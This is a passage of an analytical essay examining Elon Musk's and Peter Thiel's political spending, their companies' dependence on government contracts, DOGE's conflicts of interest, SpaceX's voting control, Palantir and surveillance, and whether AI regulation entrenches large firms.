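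In May 2025 Musk had said of political spending, "I think I've done enough." He could easily afford to spend more. His fortune was around $1 trillion in October, so $486 million was about 0.05% of it, equivalent to roughly $100 for a household worth $200,000.

Spending on this scale doesn't reliably win elections. In April 2025 Musk and groups tied to him spent more than $20 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, and his candidate lost by ten points. The danger comes after an election, when legislators who depend on one donor may hesitate to regulate his companies. Trump's Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado, but the administration already opposed state AI laws, so Musk's donations may not be the reason.

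Thiel spends far less than Musk but chooses candidates earlier. He gave $1.25 million to support Trump in 2016. In 2022 he backed 16 House and Senate candidates, according to Lehmann's *The Banality of Peter Thiel's Evil* (2026). Most of the money went to two men who had worked for him. JD Vance, for whom Thiel gave about $15 million, won his Senate race and is now vice president. Blake Masters, the co-author of *Zero to One*, lost. Thiel sat out the 2024 election and is again giving to House Republicans. Backing an unknown who becomes vice president gives a donor more influence than the dollar amount suggests. But Thiel is reportedly uneasy about Vance's closeness to the pope, so he evidently doesn't control Vance.

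Thiel also co-founded Dialog, a private club whose members discuss politics and technology off the record. Lehmann, who is openly hostile to Thiel, draws on a membership list that leaked to Wired. The list includes Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees intelligence agencies, which are Palantir's customers. Shared membership is weak evidence of any favor, and Himes belongs to the party Thiel opposes. But the club's members can spend a weekend with people who oversee Palantir's contracts, an opportunity that ordinary citizens who object to those contracts don't have.

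### What governments buy

The American government provided 20.9% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, or about $3.9 billion, down from 25.2% in 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). SpaceX's accounts include xAI and X in every year, so the government provides more than a fifth of the revenue of its rocket and satellite business. In May 2026 the Space Force awarded SpaceX a further $6.45 billion in contracts, according to kamal's *SpaceX awarded $6.45B in Space Force contracts ahead of IPO* (2026).

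The critics are more concerned with how much the government depends on SpaceX than with how much SpaceX depends on government revenue. In 2025 SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 larger national security missions and all five American cargo and crew flights to the International Space Station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The government's dependence can grow even while its share of SpaceX's sales falls. Semafor reports that SpaceX has also warned investors that it may put its "orbital compute goals", meaning data centers in space, ahead of new government work.

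Trump and Musk quarreled in public in June 2025. Trump suggested canceling the contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts, but took it back within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to cancel. Each man could badly hurt the other, but the government had no quick replacement for SpaceX. According to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026), SpaceX's prospectus acknowledges that a worse relationship with the administration could hurt its business, and that looking too close to Washington could put off foreign customers.

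Palantir is the smaller company but depends more on the state. Governments provided a little over half of its roughly $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025. That August, the US Army combined its Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Immigration and Customs Enforcement agreed to pay about $30 million for software to track migrants, and England's National Health Service has a contract worth £330 million over seven years.

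These contracts are good evidence that both men have a large financial interest in the state, which makes it hard to describe either as simply wanting government to leave business alone. The contracts don't show that either company overcharged or won work unfairly, and SpaceX in particular has often been the cheapest bidder.

### DOGE's results and conflicts of interest

Musk suggested in 2024 that he could cut at least $2 trillion from federal spending and later lowered the target to $1 trillion. By October 2025, DOGE claimed savings of $214 billion. Reporters found serious errors in its lists of savings, including a contract worth $8 million that DOGE had counted as $8 billion. Federal spending rose by about 4% that fiscal year, mostly because of pensions, health care and interest on the debt, which DOGE had little power to change. The federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth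 in 2025. Musk later called the project "somewhat successful" and said he wouldn't do it again.

Slobodian and Tarnoff think that judging DOGE by its savings misses the point. They argue that it opened agencies' separate databases to one another, and so to companies such as Palantir that connect data. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to share more of their records, and Palantir's federal business grew quickly that year. But Palantir already had many of these customers, and it denied building a single database of Americans. The evidence shows that DOGE helped create an opportunity for Palantir, but there is much less evidence about whether anyone designed DOGE for that purpose.

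Musk's conflicts of interest were unusually large. In April 2025, Democratic staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee counted 65 actual or potential enforcement actions against his companies at 11 agencies and estimated the possible penalties at $2.37 billion. The estimate came from Musk's political opponents, and many of the cases might have come to nothing. Even so, DOGE, which Musk led, had access to agencies that were investigating him.

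The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is the clearest example. In late January 2025 X announced a partnership with Visa to offer payments, which the bureau could have supervised. Ten days later, with DOGE staff inside the agency, Musk posted "CFPB RIP". Republicans had wanted to abolish the bureau for years, so the same thing might have happened without him. But while Musk praised transparency in the Oval Office, his own financial disclosure was confidential, so nobody outside the administration could check whether he had kept out of decisions that affected his companies.

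### Who can overrule the owners

Musk held about 82.3% of SpaceX's votes after its June 2026 share sale. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that figure assuming the banks used their full option to buy more shares, and SpaceX later confirmed that they had. SpaceX is a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from requirements such as having a majority of independent directors.

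Overseers of several large funds objected that SpaceX's other shareholders would bear most of the financial risk but have no real say in running the company, according to Fortune (2026). The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) complained in a letter to SpaceX that Musk's extra votes never expire. It wants companies to return to one vote per share within seven years of going public. Meta and Alphabet also give their founders extra votes. The usual defense is that these votes let founders pursue long-term projects without interference from impatient investors, as Fortune (2026) explains in an article about the planned share sale. SpaceX is a good example, since developing a reusable rocket took years of expensive failures.

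Equal voting would give power to investors, who have no duty to represent the public, and some might push xAI to race even harder. But someone could then stop Musk. The merger with xAI put a frontier AI laboratory, a social network and the country's main launch provider under Musk's voting control. A government that wanted to punish xAI severely would now be punishing a company it needs for national security. No regulator is known to have backed down for this reason, so for now it is only a risk.

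Thiel has less control over Palantir. He and two other founders, chief executive Alex Karp and Stephen Cohen, hold special shares that can give them together just under half the votes, even if they sell most of their stock. Thiel is chairman and could probably stop a major project if Karp agreed, but he doesn't run the company day to day.

### Palantir and the surveillance state

Palantir is the hardest part of Thiel's record to reconcile with his warnings about a government that monitors everyone, because a surveillance state would need software very much like Palantir's. The software connects records that agencies keep separately, such as visas, arrests, addresses and license plates, so that an analyst can search for one person across all of them.

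Thiel's oldest answer is that good software protects liberty. In 2013 he told Forbes that he had founded Palantir to "reduce terrorism while preserving civil liberties." Palantir's products can limit which records each analyst may see, and they log every search. These controls are an improvement if the alternative is collecting everything and letting everyone look. Preventing attacks also prevents the panic in which voters accept emergency powers. This is a good argument, and it also applies to AI incident reports, which Thiel does not support.

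The weakness is that Palantir's customers control the safeguards. An agency decides who may see what, so one that wants to abuse the system can change the permissions or ignore the logs. Better software also makes surveillance cheaper, so agencies can do more of it. Limits on searches protect people only if courts and legislators enforce them, and Thiel elsewhere finds such democratic constraints unsatisfactory.

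Thiel gave a newer answer in San Francisco in 2025. According to transcripts quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’*, he conceded that companies like PayPal and Palantir "get partially co-opted", but said they will never be "simply in sync with DC." The admission is surprisingly frank, but it isn't much of a defense. "Co-opted" is a fair description of PayPal, which began as an attempt to escape government control of money and failed, but Palantir set out from the start to sell software to intelligence agencies.

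Thiel could give a better answer from his own theory. He fears a world state, and Palantir sells to particular nations, which he thinks can hold one back. But according to Reason, he also told the San Francisco audience that America is both "ground zero of the one-world state" and the center of resistance to it. If he means this, he is selling powerful tools to the government he considers most likely to become the tyranny he fears.

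His complaint about financial surveillance in the same lectures is even harder to reconcile with his business. In 2018 Palantir, which he chairs, signed an Internal Revenue Service contract worth up to $99 million to help the agency's criminal investigators connect financial records.

This suggests that Thiel judges surveillance partly by who is using it. His warning could still be true, and he may know more than most people about what such systems can do. He could make the warning more credible by naming a contract that Palantir should refuse.

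### Motives and costs

Defenders of both men often reply, correctly, that a motive doesn't settle whether a claim is true. This is a good answer to critics who only allege insincerity, but not to Schaake, whose objection never relied on motives. Motives still matter when people have to take someone's word. Only xAI's staff can check Musk's assurance that an unreleased model is safe, so his financial interest is a good reason to want an outside inspector. Thiel's argument about treaties doesn't raise this problem, because anyone can check it against the history of treaties.

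A second reply is that both men have taken positions that harmed their own interests. The evidence for this is good in Musk's case. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (2025), Kenneth Gillingham and three colleagues at Yale compared counties with many Democratic voters to other counties, before and after Musk became openly partisan. They estimated that his politics had lost Tesla at least a million car sales in the US between October 2022 and April 2025. Someone who cared only about profit would have kept quiet. On AI, Musk supported SB 1047 against xAI's interest, though this did him no harm in the end because the governor vetoed the bill.

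Thiel's views have hurt him mostly socially. When he endorsed Trump in 2016, another Facebook director told him that it showed "catastrophically bad judgment". The endorsement turned out to serve his interests very well, but he could not have known that it would. His lectures have brought him ridicule and no obvious commercial benefit. It is much harder to find a position he has taken on AI policy that would have cost him money.

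### Regulation that protects large companies

The defenders' best reply is that regulation can also increase corporate power. Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry gains control of the rules and uses them to protect itself from competitors. George Stigler, who won a Nobel Prize partly for this work, argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps newcomers out. It does so partly because compliance has fixed costs. If an AI law cost every developer $20 million a year, SpaceX's bill would equal less than three hours of its recent AI capital spending, while many start-ups could not pay.

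Europe's privacy law, in force since 2018, is good evidence of the effect. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that soon after the law took effect, websites cut the number of outside technology companies they used by about 15%, and the market became more concentrated, with Google gaining share. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store. Some of those apps may have been abusing people's data, but the law also burdened small companies that weren't.

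Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who worked with Thiel and Musk at PayPal, called Amodei's November 2026 plan "regulatory capture". Amodei runs a leading AI company, and the outside testing and waiting period in his plan could both hurt competitors more than his own company. Sacks has interests too. In late 2025 the New York Times counted 449 AI-related investments among his holdings, though he disputed the paper's account of his conflicts.

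Whether the waiting period would protect Anthropic depends on how the rule is worded. If each company had to wait whenever it greatly improved on its own previous model, everyone would slow down and the leader would stay ahead. If the wait applied only to models much stronger than any already on the market, the leader would wait while its competitors caught up. A legislature worried about capture should prefer the second wording, but that wording would also give competitors a reason to keep racing. Testing costs are easier to address because a law can exempt small developers, as New York's act does with its $500 million revenue threshold.

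Private agreements between companies raise a different problem, because customers who pay for better models would lose if all the sellers agreed to improve them more slowly. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers see the companies' public support for slowing AI as an illegal agreement among competitors.

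The suit looks weak on the public facts. American antitrust law requires an actual agreement, and courts have held that similar behavior by competitors is not enough on its own. Musk's part was to write "Dario is right". But the subscribers have identified a real danger. If a few executives privately set the pace of AI, they would plainly be exercising corporate power, even with the best intentions. A law passed by Congress largely avoids this problem, because companies may lawfully lobby for it together and voters can punish the legislators who pass it.

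The same reasoning counts against Musk's preferred system, in which rival laboratories inspect one another's models before release. Competitors that agreed to hold back a product would invite the antitrust claims that the subscribers are now making. Review by rivals would also be captured from the start, if capture means that an industry controls its own rules. Amodei's plan at least gives the final decision to a government.

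Regulation also can't be the main cause of the concentration that already exists. In a 2025 report, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, listed Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as the key players and said the list had hardly changed in two years. California's and New York's frontier AI laws had not yet taken effect, and the cost of chips and data centers had already kept most competitors out. Thiel is an awkward ally for people who worry about entrenched companies, because he advises founders to build monopolies.

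### What the evidence supports for each man

The evidence that Thiel is insincere is weak. He has worried about violence, global unity and the katechon (the force that holds back the Antichrist) since 2004, long before anyone proposed an AI law that might affect his investments. There is much stronger evidence that his beliefs suit his interests. He associates the Antichrist with treaties, tax enforcement and safety rules, but is far less critical of the surveillance tools that made him richer. His opposition to nearly every limit on AI would also leave decisions about AI to companies, whatever he intends. But Palantir's customers are mostly agencies that answer to elected governments, so he personally makes fewer public decisions than Musk does.

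Musk's warnings about AI are probably sincere too, since he gave them before he had an AI company and repeated them when it was against his interest. His newer view that companies should inspect one another is more convenient for him, and he adopted it after xAI had become a large business. The best-supported objection to Musk is that he makes public decisions as a private owner. He has decided where an army could use its communications, led cuts at agencies that regulated him, and holds enough votes at SpaceX that nobody there can outvote him. An owner with entirely good motives would have the same power, and the public still couldn't take it back quickly.
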